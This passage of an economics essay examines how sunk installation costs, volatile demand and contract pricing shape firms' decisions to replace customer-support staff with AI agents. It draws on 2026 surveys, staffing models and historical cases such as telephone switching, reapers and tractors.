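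Severance is entirely sunk. If the support team dismissed twelve people on $42,000 a year with three months' pay each, it would spend $126,000. It could avoid this by waiting for people to leave, but it would then save on wages more slowly.

### What firms budget for

The most direct evidence on the sunk share comes from a survey of nearly 750 American financial executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They asked 183 of the executives how their firms would divide their AI spending in 2026.

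| Category | Firms with 500 or more employees | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (subscriptions, services and training) | 55% | 64% |
| Developing or customising their own systems | 31% | 24% |
| Hardware | 13% | 7% |

Most of the money therefore goes on things that a firm can stop buying. In-house development is sunk, and hardware is partly sunk because a firm can resell it at a loss. The operations category also includes some sunk costs, such as training and possibly consultants' fees for installation.

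The amounts are small for most firms. The median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026 and the median smaller firm $12,500, although 30% of large firms expected to spend more than $1 million. In a separate survey, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. A few heavy spenders raise that average, and more than half of firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee. Even at $2,068 per employee, spending on a team of twenty would be only about $41,000, or 2% of the cost of connecting an agent to the support team's old record systems.

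Averages from consultancies are very different. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million, puts average planned spending at $188 million per organisation over twelve months. This average includes the world's largest companies, so it is a poor guide to spending at the typical firm. None of these surveys gives the cost of a single project.

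These budgets also cover uses of AI that replace nobody, such as a chatbot that helps staff write emails. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, found that AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms. Cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and made more operational investment in it. With those two factors held constant, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. This suggests that replacing staff takes more than buying subscriptions, though the correlation doesn't prove that investment causes job cuts. The sunk share of a replacement project is therefore probably higher than that of a firm's whole AI budget.

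### Work that budgets leave out

Much of the work of installing an agent isn't counted as AI spending because the firm's own staff do it. Ngo and Waddell (2026), in *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District*, surveyed more than 250 firms for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Among firms whose capital investment had grown, 40% put none of it into AI, and another 30% put in less than a tenth. A computer services firm said its answer left out the "significant investment in time" its staff were making to develop AI tools. An internet marketing firm mentioned its internal spending on governance, training and tooling.

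Pereira and colleagues interviewed people behind 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations, and 77% named change management, data quality or process redesign as the hardest thing to fix. The interviews didn't measure how much these problems cost. Pereira and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that companies spend up to $10 on process redesign, retraining and other intangibles for every $1 of tangible technology investment. That ratio doesn't give the sunk share of an agent project, because it is an upper figure from earlier technology and renting an agent involves little tangible investment. It does suggest that the price of the technology can be a small part of the total cost.

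Most companies may not have paid to redesign jobs around AI yet. In a Deloitte survey described by Mousicos (2026) in *Study*, an article on the news site Tech.co, 84% of companies had not done so. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which measures how much time and memory agents use on test tasks, says that a study of real deployments must also count supervision, correction, integration, maintenance and the consequences of errors.

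AI companies are now investing in this work themselves. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026) reports that between May and July 2026 four technology providers committed roughly $9 billion to placing their own engineers inside customers' businesses. The total includes $4 billion for the OpenAI Deployment Company and $1.5 billion for a venture that Anthropic formed with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm. OpenAI (2026) said its venture's engineers would work on complex problems in demanding environments.

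The $9 billion does not show what one customer pays. If a customer pays for the engineers upfront, the customer bears the sunk cost. If the vendor pays them and recovers the money through usage fees, the vendor bears it, and would then have reason to ask for a long contract or a minimum payment. Either would again commit the customer to paying, though over several years.

### Bills above plan

Running costs are also larger than firms expected. In a survey for McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93% of respondents said they had exceeded their AI budgets. McKinsey and the other consultancies that survey firms about these costs also sell advice on controlling them. Hämäläinen says spending has grown because companies ask agents to do far more reasoning and vendors keep some of the efficiency gains as profit.

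A firm can reduce a higher-than-planned bill by using the agent less, so the bill lowers the yearly saving but isn't a sunk cost. In KPMG's survey, 49% of organisations had scaled back agent deployments or delayed further rollout because costs began to outweigh value. Cutting back an installed agent helps only if its running costs are substantial, so the firms that scaled back must have had costs they could still avoid. Delaying a rollout also avoids new installation costs, which fits the option argument for waiting.

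High usage bills can also raise the sunk share by leading firms to build their own tools. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that in a survey by the consultancy EY, 98% of respondents whose organisations used token-based tools had reconsidered some part of their approach because of the cost. EY (2026) also found that many were developing custom software in-house. The computer services firm in Ngo and Waddell's survey was building its own tools partly to avoid high token costs. Such a firm replaces a bill it could stop paying with development work it could never sell. This makes sense if the firm expects heavy use to last, but the firm stands to lose more if demand falls.

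### Projects that fail

A firm may have to pay for a failed attempt before it gets a working agent. Pereira and colleagues found that 61% of the successful projects they studied followed an earlier failure. They call the cost of these failures sunk because it may never appear in the later project's accounts. Some of that spending bought useful experience. The sample leaves out firms that failed and gave up, so it can't show how often projects fail.

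*Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) describes a broader but weaker source, a survey of 2,005 executives by Genpact, which sells AI services. In the survey, 79% of the executives said their organisations had agents in production, though some may have been counting chatbots. On average, 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded in the past two years delivered the expected value. The executives judged their own results, and an initiative can fall short of expectations without failing.

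If half of all attempts did fail completely, firms would pay for two installations, on average, for each success. The support team's $2 million installation would then break even at a saving of $400,000 a year instead of $200,000, and the adoption threshold at 20% volatility would rise from $312,000 to $624,000. The team's saving of $433,000 would no longer justify adoption. This is a worst case, because a firm that finds the problem in a cheap pilot loses much less than $2 million.

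Few firms measure how quickly their AI projects pay for themselves, so evidence is thin. In KPMG's survey, 76% of leaders said AI was delivering meaningful value, but only 7% said their organisation had reached the stage of established returns. Only 15% of Genpact's respondents had fully connected their AI investments to profit and loss. With the savings calculated earlier, the support team would recover Agentforce's implementation fee in three to eight months, but would need more than four and a half years to recover the $2 million cost of connecting to old systems.

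Firms can limit their losses by starting small. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan used agents for six months to process about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The agents saved it a significant amount, and it planned to extend them to other lines. Salesforce started with hundreds of agents for its own use, then cut back to a few that it thought would bring specific benefits.

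### The two-period example with part of the cost sunk

In the original example, the agent saves $200,000 this year and then $300,000 or $100,000 a year, depending on what the retailer decides. The firm does $391,000 better by waiting a year to learn that decision than by paying $2 million now.

Suppose the vendor replaces part of the $2 million with a yearly fee that has the same present value as that part and ends if the firm switches the agent off. If the first payment is due on installation and the discount rate is 10%, a fee of $181,818 a year is worth $2 million.

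| Share sunk | Paid at the start | Yearly fee | If the retailer cuts back, the firm | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | none | keeps the agent | $391,000 |
| 50% | $1 million | $90,909 | keeps the agent | $391,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $145,455 | switches it off | $164,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $172,727 | switches it off | $27,000 |
| 0% | nothing | $181,818 | switches it off | −$18,000 |

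Converting half of the cost into a fee changes nothing, because the firm would not use its right to cancel. Even if the retailer cuts back, the agent saves $100,000 a year, more than the $90,909 fee, so the firm keeps it running.

If less than 45% of the cost is sunk, the fee exceeds $100,000 and the firm would cancel after bad news, so installing too early loses only the sunk part. With 20% sunk, the firm has a one in two chance of losing $400,000, which is worth $364,000 today. Half of $364,000, minus the $18,000 cost of delay, gives a gain from waiting of $164,000. Each percentage point moved from the upfront payment to the fee lowers that gain by about $9,100. At 2% sunk, or $40,000, the firm is indifferent between waiting and installing now, and below that it should install at once.

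Fees per conversation protect the firm better, because they fall when there is less work even if the firm keeps the agent. If the fee were proportional to the saving, the firm would gain $164,000 by waiting when half of the installation cost is sunk, and $27,000 when a fifth is. It should install at once if less than 14% is sunk.

### Where real projects seem to fall

In Baslandze and colleagues' figures, in-house development is 31% of a large firm's yearly AI spending, and development and hardware together are 44%. These shares are too high for a whole project if the firm develops the system once but pays for operations every year. If it pays for development and hardware once and for operations over five years, development is 11% of the total cost at a 10% discount rate.

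The 11% estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out training and the time of the firm's own staff. If that staff time cost as much as the whole first-year budget, the sunk share would be about 35%. In the example with a fixed yearly fee, the firm gains about $82,000 by waiting when 11% is sunk and $300,000 when 35% is. Both shares are far above 2%, the level at which the firm no longer gains by waiting.

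The support team could fall well outside this range. Over five years, Agentforce's implementation fee would be between 4% and 11% of what the team pays for that agent, excluding consultants and staff time. If the team chose Fin but had to connect it to the old record systems, the $2 million would be 87% of the total. The sunk share of the same agent's cost can therefore be small at a company with modern software and close to 100% at a competitor with old systems.

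The sunk cost also has to be large compared with the saving, and for most firms it probably isn't. If 31% of the median large firm's $300,000 AI budget is sunk, the sunk cost is $93,000. At 20% volatility, a firm should spend that much once it expects to save about $14,500 a year, and the agent saves $21,600 a year for each member of the support team. The budgets that most firms report are therefore too small to explain years of waiting. The option argument can explain such a delay only if the cost is closer to $2 million, because of old software, a long redesign or repeated failures, or if the saving is much smaller than the support team's.

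## Whether volatile demand favours people or agents

Uncertain demand gives a firm a reason to delay installing an agent. It also affects how the firm divides work between people and machines once it can use both, and two recent models give opposite results. The first assumes that a firm can pay for workers only when it needs them, so unpredictable demand keeps people employed alongside cheaper robots. The second assumes that a firm can cut its spending on AI in a slump but is committed to its staff, so unpredictable demand favours AI.

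### Robots that can't keep up with demand

Fornino and Manera (2022), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, assume that a robot can do everything a worker does, at a lower running cost. Even so, people keep some of the work, because each firm's demand rises and falls unpredictably, and the faster the firm installs or removes robots, the more each one costs. In the basic model, by contrast, the firm can hire and dismiss people instantly and for free.

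Firms generally keep employing people only when demand is volatile and robots have sunk costs. A firm that knows its future demand installs enough robots to meet it and then employs nobody. A firm with volatile demand that could add or remove robots freely would match them to demand every week and also employ nobody. A firm facing both volatile demand and sunk costs sometimes has too few robots, and then it hires people to make up the difference. The one exception is that if robots wear out and replacements are expensive enough to install, some people keep their jobs even when demand is steady.

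The firm could own enough robots for its busiest month, but a robot that stands idle saves nothing. Suppose a robot costs *p* and saves *Ω* a year when it is working, and a share *δ* of robots wears out each year. At a discount rate *r*, even a robot that is never idle is worth only *Ω*/(*r* + *δ*). Installing *X* robots a year costs *ψX*²/2 on top of their price, so the last one adds *ψX*. A firm that maintains *R* robots has to install *δR* a year, and the largest number worth maintaining satisfies

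*p* + *ψδR* = *Ω*/(*r* + *δ*).

When demand exceeds what these robots can produce, people do the remaining work, however long the boom lasts. Even if the price of robots is zero, a high enough adjustment cost *ψ* still leaves work for people.

The jobs that survive are unstable. In simulations, firms hire people in short bursts when demand jumps and let them go when it falls. Fornino and Manera also mention Tesla, which hired thousands of workers to clear its backlog of Model 3 orders after its attempt at radical automation failed. Tesla's case supports their argument about adjustment costs better than their argument about volatility, because the main problem was getting the robots to work.

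### How much the price of a robot matters

In their 2020 draft, Fornino and Manera fit the model to thirteen American manufacturing industries. Robots became cheaper between 2010 and 2014, but firms did not buy many more, which implies that adjustment costs are high. In the car industry, these costs come to 3.3 times the purchase price. Separate data on spot-welding robots in American car plants give a ratio of 3.0. In 2014, a robot cost about $33,000, and programming, installation, safety equipment and project management cost another $100,000.

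The table shows what happens when each obstacle to automation shrinks by 70%. The middle column applies the formula above to the car industry at unchanged wages. The last column gives Fornino and Manera's own results for manufacturing as a whole, which allow wages and prices to adjust.

| What falls by 70% | Work that car firms would give robots | Manufacturing employment |
|---|---|---|
| Price of robots | 1.1 times as much | −0.11% |
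| Adjustment costs | 3.3 times as much | about −1% |
| Workers' productivity relative to robots | up to 12 times as much | −20% |

The price of a robot has little effect on how many robots firms keep, because it is a small part of the total cost. Adjustment costs rise with the pace of installation, so if they average 3.3 times the price, they are 6.6 times the price for the last robot installed. Even if robots were free, car firms would keep only about 15% more of them. Better robots would have a much larger effect, because each one replaces more people and is also worth more to install.

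The fitted adjustment costs may be too high, because anything else that stopped firms from buying cheaper robots, such as too little work to keep them busy, would be counted as an adjustment cost. The model may also understate job losses. In the model, one more robot per thousand employees reduces employment by 0.01% to 0.1%, whereas the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated 0.2% from American local labour markets.

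The important assumption for AI agents is that the firm owns its robots. If it could rent them and change the number at will, it would use only robots, because they are cheaper than workers. Fornino and Manera treat a lease with penalties for leaving early as a form of ownership. By that standard, a yearly contract for agent software resembles owning a few robots. Fin's charge per resolved conversation is close to a perfect rental market, so volatile demand would not protect support staff from an agent priced this way.

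People can also lose their advantage if they become harder to hire and dismiss. When Fornino and Manera add hiring and firing costs to their model, human work shrinks, and most of the fall happens before people are as costly to adjust as robots. In one simulation, the price of robots suddenly drops to zero. Jobs disappear more slowly at first where hiring and firing are expensive, but after about ten years fewer remain there than in the flexible market, and robots eventually do almost all the work.

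### When staff are the fixed cost

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) instead treat workers as the fixed cost and AI as the variable one. Their examples are law practices, accountants and design studios that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a full team of specialists working with it. The firm pays the team's salaries whether or not clients come, but pays for AI by the job.

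A team lets the firm charge more for better work, so it keeps a larger share of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. Suppose AI fees take 25 cents of each dollar if the AI works mostly alone and 10 cents if the team works with it. The difference, 0.15, is the team's margin advantage *κ*. With sales of *M*, the team brings in *κM* more than the AI would, and the firm should keep it only if

*κM* > saved payroll.

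If cutting the team would save $300,000 a year, keeping it is worthwhile only if annual sales exceed $300,000/0.15 = $2 million. At $2.5 million, the team earns an extra $375,000, which is more than the firm would save by cutting it. At $1.5 million, the team earns only $225,000 extra, and the firm does better with AI. If improved AI reduced the team's margin advantage to 0.10, the sales threshold would rise to $3 million.

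Fixed AI fees strengthen the case for keeping the team. If the AI required $42,000 a year in software seats, as Agentforce does for the support team, replacing the specialists would save only $258,000, and the firm should keep them whenever sales exceed $1.72 million. Banerjee and Wang use the rule mainly to study how layoffs across a region reduce demand for every firm there, but it also applies to a single firm.

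They also include one-off switching costs. With a 10% discount rate and steady sales, a firm that must pay $2 million to integrate the AI should replace the team only if doing so raises profit by at least $200,000 a year, which happens when sales are below about $0.67 million. If recruiting and training a new team costs $200,000, a firm that has automated should rebuild its team only when sales exceed $2.13 million. Between those two sales levels, a firm should keep whichever it already has, as in Dixit's model.

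Low sales favour AI in this model, but volatile sales don't, at least on average. A firm whose sales alternate between $1.5 million and $3.5 million gains as much from its team over time as one with steady sales of $2.5 million, because Banerjee and Wang assume that a team of fixed size can serve any number of clients. A firm that can't borrow through the bad years may still prefer AI. In most firms, though, a team can handle only a limited amount of work, so volatility does matter.

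### Paying only for use

Hospitals and call centres have long faced the same choice between two kinds of staff. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (2026) describes a manager who fixes the number of regular staff in advance and, once demand is known, calls in extra staff who are equally good but cost more. In the simplest version, one more regular worker is worth hiring only if the chance of needing that worker exceeds the cost of a regular worker divided by the cost of an extra one. If a regular worker costs $7 and an extra one costs $10, that chance must be above 70%.

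The same rule applies to both models. Suppose a firm must settle an average of 5,000 disputed refunds a month. In a steady year it gets exactly 5,000 every month, and in a volatile year it gets either 2,500 or 7,500, with equal probability. The table shows who does the work under two sets of prices per refund.

| The firm pays regardless of use for | It pays only for use of | People's share of steady work | People's share of volatile work |
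|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, at $5 | On-call staff, at $7 | None | Half |
| Permanent staff, at $7 | An AI agent, at $10 | All | Half |

In both rows, the firm buys enough fixed capacity for 2,500 refunds and always uses it. Capacity for the next 5,000 would stand idle half the time, which would double its cost per refund, so the firm handles the peaks with whichever input it can pay for by use. Volatility favours that input, whether it is a person or an agent. The $10 for the agent includes the expected cost of its mistakes. For password resets, the agent is cheaper however busy the staff are, so volatility makes no difference.

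Temporary peaks can therefore be a reason to install an agent soon. Without one, the firm in the second row would need permanent staff for 7,500 refunds, at $52,500 a month. With an agent, it would spend an average of $42,500 a month and save $120,000 a year, enough to justify an integration cost of up to $1.2 million at a 10% discount rate. If volume were steady, the agent would save nothing on these refunds. Waiting would not help, because next year's peaks will look like this year's.

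The calculation assumes that the firm has no cheaper way to cover a peak, but some firms have one. *Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions* (2025), which draws on work with Amazon's delivery business, distinguishes drivers the company must schedule well ahead from gig workers it can add close to the day. If on-call staff would settle refunds for $8 each, the firm would use them for the peaks instead of the agent. Moore (2026), in *Holiday hiring looks different this year. Here's why*, reports that retailers are making fewer large announcements of holiday hiring and creating more part-time roles. Weak sales or a wish for flexible staff could explain this as easily as AI.

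### Peaks that an agent passes on to people

An agent can answer almost any number of customers at once, but it rarely works without people, since customers whose problems it can't solve still need staff. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models how firms divide customers between channels. It assumes that chatbots can scale almost without limit but can't stay with a customer while introducing them to a human colleague.

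The number of staff needed at a peak depends on what customers ask about. Suppose the support team's agent normally resolves 60% of 10,000 monthly conversations and leaves 4,000 to eight people, and then 5,000 more conversations arrive in one month.

| What the extra customers want | Share of extra conversations the agent resolves | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| To track a parcel before Christmas | All | 8 |
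| The usual mixture | 60% | 12 |
| Advice on a recall that the agent knows nothing about | None | 18 |

Even in the middle case, the agent does not make human work any steadier in percentage terms. When total volume rises by half, so does the number of staff the firm needs, though that means four extra people instead of ten.

People may also have to check what the agent does. *Queue & AI* (2026) gives a condition for when AI can relieve an overloaded team. Let a conversation take a person *a* minutes, and let one handled by AI take *b* minutes of human time for review and for correcting errors. If *V* conversations arrive and staff have *C* minutes, the firm must give AI at least a share

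*x* = (*Va* − *C*)/(*V*(*a* − *b*))

of the conversations. Suppose the twenty staff have 150,000 minutes a month, enough for 10,000 conversations of fifteen minutes each, and 15,000 arrive. If each AI conversation takes six minutes of human time, the firm has to give AI at least 56% of them to prevent a growing backlog. If it takes ten minutes, AI has to handle every one. If it takes more than ten, AI can't clear the peak at all, although it still saves time on each conversation.

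*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) recommends that managers let more of the AI's work through unchecked when the queue is long, because a fixed rule, such as reviewing everything in which the AI has less than 90% confidence, can cause severe delays during a surge. The firm then accepts more mistakes in its busiest weeks, so the full cost per conversation rises with demand even if the vendor's price does not.

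The vendor's bill also becomes less predictable. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) considers a firm that has to fit both staff and their AI use into one budget, with a reserve in case use is higher than planned. If each of 100 employees has a monthly AI bill that typically varies by $1,000, independently of the others, the firm needs a reserve of about $16,500 to cover 95% of months. One more employee would raise it by only $82, so volatile bills barely affect hiring. But customer demand tends to push up everyone's use at once, and if the bills all rose and fell together, the reserve would be ten times as large. Volatility makes employees more expensive if swings in use are assumed to stay the same size whatever the firm plans, but it makes AI more expensive if they are assumed to grow with planned use.

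### When the work itself changes

A retailer that receives the same number of messages every month may still change its refund rules, launch products or face a new consumer law, so the content of its work can be volatile even when the volume is steady. Fornino and Manera suggest extending their model to this kind of volatility, which comes from the complexity of a machine's surroundings, by giving robots productivity shocks that don't affect people. They think machines may never match people's flexibility across tasks.

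Temporary peaks in volume favour agents, but content volatility favours people. Usage pricing lets a firm avoid paying for conversations that don't arrive, but each time the work changes, the firm still has a new sunk cost to rewrite instructions, test the agent again or connect it to a new system. Suppose each change costs the support team $100,000 more with an agent than with staff alone. Without these changes, the agent saves about $233,000 a year more than it needs to break even. With two changes a year, the firm is still slightly better off with the agent, but with three it would do better with staff alone.

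Whether a change costs close to $100,000 depends on what changes. A robot arm needs new programming and perhaps new safety barriers when the product changes. A language model can often follow a new refund policy once it is written down, much as a new employee would. The cost is higher if the new policy requires approval from a system the agent can't reach, or if mistakes are so expensive that the firm must test hundreds of cases before it trusts the agent again. Firms whose rules change often but whose software stays the same may therefore find agents nearly as flexible as people.

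An agent may also get worse without anybody changing it, because customers start asking different things. In the simulations in *Operating Imperfect AI*, the savings from adjusting the policy to these shifts, rather than keeping it fixed, grow as the environment becomes more turbulent. A firm whose customers' questions change often therefore needs people to monitor the agent for decline, even in months when demand is low.

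The two kinds of volatility often occur together. A product recall brings both more messages and unfamiliar ones, so the agent is least useful when the firm most needs extra capacity. A firm that had cut its team to eight would have to find ten people who know the products well enough to give advice, probably within days. A firm that faces this risk has reason to keep more staff than its average volume requires, or to train people in other departments to help.

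### Automation and temporary staff in Europe

If people cover peaks in demand because machines are slow to adjust, firms that automate should rely more on temporary staff. Data from Italy fit this prediction. *The complementarity between automation and flexible labour contracts* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2025) uses surveys of about 10,450 firms from 2015 and 2018. Between the two surveys, 18% of the firms invested in robots, internet-connected devices, big data or augmented reality. The paper compares them with firms that had not invested but were similar in size, industry, region, workforce and recent growth.

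The number of workers on flexible contracts, such as fixed-term, on-call and freelance contracts, rose about nine percentage points more at the firms that automated. Robots and connected devices account for most of the difference. The share of workers on such contracts also rose, but that result is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Firms that automated also grew, and growing firms often start new employees on temporary contracts. After allowing for growth, nearly two-thirds of the link between automation and flexible contracts remains. Firms that only planned to automate showed no similar shift towards flexible contracts, which makes it less likely that forward-looking managers explain both the automation and the contracts. Traverso and colleagues still describe the result as an association, because other differences between the firms may explain it.

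They regard modern machines as flexible, because a firm can reprogram them, and argue that flexible machines and flexible staff make each other more valuable. Fornino and Manera instead regard machines as rigid and argue that firms use flexible staff to make up for this. Both explanations predict more temporary contracts at firms that automate. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how volatile each firm's demand was, since in Fornino and Manera's model a firm with steady demand has little use for temporary staff.

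Traverso and colleagues also describe how technology can make people more flexible. In Amazon's warehouses, smart shelves and real-time instructions reduced the training workers needed, so the company could more easily bring in temporary staff when orders rose. An AI assistant that guided new support staff through a refund would have a similar effect, making it easier for people to compete with agents for work when demand peaks.

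Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, found a similar pattern across thirteen EU countries between 2006 and 2018. Exposure to robots raised the share of workers in jobs with less security or fewer hours than they wanted by 1.21 percentage points on average, mainly through fixed-term contracts. The effect was weaker in more unionised groups of workers. Automation explained only about 4% of the differences between countries in the growth of such work.

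Lewandowski and Szymczak found that laws protecting employees from dismissal made no detectable difference to how robots affected the kind of contracts people had. They see this as evidence against Fornino and Manera's argument that rigid employment rules weaken people's advantage over machines. It is only a partial test, because that argument concerns how many people firms employ in the long run.

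Software and databases had no robust effect on this kind of work. They resemble AI agents more than welding robots do, because a firm can usually extend software to more work without installing new machines, so it needs fewer temporary staff when demand peaks. The lack of a robust effect fits this explanation, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

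## What earlier automation waves show

Employers took decades to adopt some earlier machines that could replace workers or animals. Economic historians have worked out who adopted each machine first and how long the change took, but the length depends on the starting date they choose. A patent often came long before the machine worked well, so a lag counted from the patent includes years when nobody had reason to buy. The three explanations for delay apply only to the later years, when an employer could have saved money by installing the machine but did not.

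### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

On early telephone networks, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) try to explain why the change took about ninety years.

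In slides for a 2023 talk, Feigenbaum and Gross list fixed costs, uncertainty and poor information among the usual reasons for slow adoption, and argue that AT&T should have been able to overcome all of them. It was America's largest employer, with powerful managers and easy access to capital. It tested automatic switches for years and made its own equipment, so it didn't depend on outside suppliers. Regulators limited its return on capital, but that gave it a reason to buy equipment, because it could use the cost to justify higher telephone rates.

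AT&T had less reason than most firms to fear that a new exchange would stand idle, because it had little competition and the number of calls Americans made rose about sixfold between 1902 and 1937. Its history shows that automation can be delayed for a long time even without volatile demand, but not how much volatile demand would have lengthened the delay.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay partly to the many other activities that depended on operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. To replace them, AT&T needed new handsets, new directories, equipment to link manual and automatic exchanges, and regulators' approval for new rates. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, but dials had only numbers, so AT&T added letters. It also had to teach the public to dial, partly through announcements in newspapers, on the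 radio and before films.

They capture this in a model of a firm with *n* activities that all depend on one shared task, as AT&T's depended on connecting calls. Each activity therefore combines the shared task with a task of its own. Its cost starts at 1 and falls by *α*/2 for each of the two tasks that the firm automates. It also falls by *β* if people do both tasks or machines do both, because mixing the two causes friction. The cost of each activity is then

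- 1 − *β* if people do everything,
- 1 − *α*/2 if the firm automates only the shared task,
- 1 − *α* − *β* if it automates everything.

Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15. When people do all the work, each activity costs 0.85. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, so the firm wouldn't do it even if the machine were free. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but a firm with five activities must pay for six installations. It does best to keep its operators until the machines improve or it has enough customers to spread the expense.

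To see how much else changed, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records to find when cities moved to dial service, then matched those dates with census data. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the number of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers rose. These changes fit a wider reorganisation, but they don't show how many years it added to the transition.

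Once AT&T had started, size decided which places came next.

| Cities by population in 1910 | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 50 largest | 98% |
| 51st to 100th | 79% |
| 101st to 500th | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

Size mattered so much because the work of a manual exchange grew faster than its number of subscribers. *Q* subscribers have *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about one billion for 45,000 subscribers. If an automatic switch saves a fixed amount per possible connection, a town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city saves only about a hundredth as much. Cities where more young women already had jobs were no quicker to automate, though operators were presumably harder to hire there.

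The delay between automatic switches becoming worth their cost and AT&T installing them therefore accounts for less than half of the ninety years. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found no real savings, and automatic switches took until about 1917 to match operators on speed and accuracy. That year AT&T began recommending them for large cities, and nearly all the largest had some dial service within 23 years. The places that switched later were mainly small towns, where the savings took longer to cover the cost.

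Neither monopoly nor American regulation seems to explain the delay. The change also took decades where the state ran the telephones, lasting from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. More competition might even have slowed AT&T down. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research that found cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns, probably because a plant that sells less has more trouble recovering the sunk cost.

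Operators felt the change at once, since a small city usually switched in a single night. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years after the switch, the operators themselves were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

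### Reapers that farmers shared

Obed Hussey patented a reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but few farmers bought one until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) recounts Paul David's explanation from the 1960s, which resembles the scale view of AI agents. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it was worth buying only above some minimum acreage. By the 1850s, farms were growing as grain production moved to the Midwest, and railway building was raising wages there, which lowered the minimum acreage.

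The minimum acreage at which a reaper is worth buying is its yearly cost divided by the labour cost it saves per acre. Suppose a reaper costs $135, the cash price one maker advertised in 1860, and saves 75 cents an acre. If it lasts ten years and the interest rate is 6%, its yearly cost is about 13% of its price, made up of 10% for wear and 3% for interest on half the price, which is roughly the average value still tied up in the machine. The minimum is then 23 acres of grain. If the reaper lasts five years and the interest rate is 10%, the yearly cost is 25% of the price and the minimum is 45 acres.

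Historians disagreed about the minimum acreage at which buying a reaper paid. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979), Olmstead defended his revision of two of David's assumptions, which raised the minimum by about 93%. A higher minimum would make it harder to explain why so many farmers bought reapers in the 1850s. In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), Olmstead had already argued that farmers could use one reaper on more than one farm. In a random sample of McCormick's sales records, farmers bought 24% of reapers jointly in 1854 and 23% in 1859.

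Owners also cut grain for their neighbours. Olmstead cites an 1858 price of 62.5 cents an acre for hiring a mower, a similar machine for cutting hay. At that rate, the owner of a $135 machine with a yearly cost of 25% of its price could cover that cost by cutting 54 acres for other people, not counting the cost of horses and a driver.

A farmer who hired a reaper had no sunk cost. He paid by the acre, much as the support team pays Fin by the conversation, and he could go back to cutting by hand the next summer. The reaper's owner bore the sunk cost and spread it over more land. Few farmers could share a reaper, because neighbouring farms' grain ripened at about the same time. Thousands of firms can use the same AI agent at once, even at their busiest, so renting should speed the adoption of AI agents more than it did the adoption of reapers.

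Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers of reapers, and concluded that local markets for reaping had encouraged rapid adoption. But if small farmers could share reapers, something else must explain the lag of about twenty years in adoption. Olmstead thought the early machines were crude, heavy and unreliable. Hussey's clogged in damp grain, according to Rhodes, and the only reaper the McCormick family sold in the 1830s was returned by an unhappy customer. The family sold 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859.

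Canadian farmers adopted reapers about a decade after Americans. In *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, Pomfret (1974) tested David's approach in Canada, using the whole range of farm sizes instead of the average. He found that better design mattered most to adoption, followed by larger farms and then by changes in wages and machine prices. Unlike Olmstead, he saw no evidence that sharing reapers undermined the idea of a minimum farm size.

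Pomfret's method also explains why adoption can speed up suddenly. If many farms are about the same size, small falls in the minimum acreage that justifies buying a reaper have little effect until the minimum reaches that size. A reaper then becomes worth buying on many farms at once. The same could happen with AI agents if many firms have support teams of similar size.

### Tractors and the price of labour

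American farmers took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace horses with tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, show that this pace fits an ordinary model of economic growth, without the frictions that economists usually blame for slow adoption. Tractors kept improving throughout the period. More importantly, farming with horses took a lot of labour, so it became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. An earlier version of the paper also lists the price of horses and mules as a driving force.

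If they are right, the machines became cost-effective late for many farms, which then installed them soon after, leaving little delay for other explanations to account for. Their result shows that slow adoption alone is not evidence of hesitation. It does not prove that farmers faced no frictions, since a model without frictions can match the overall pace by accident.

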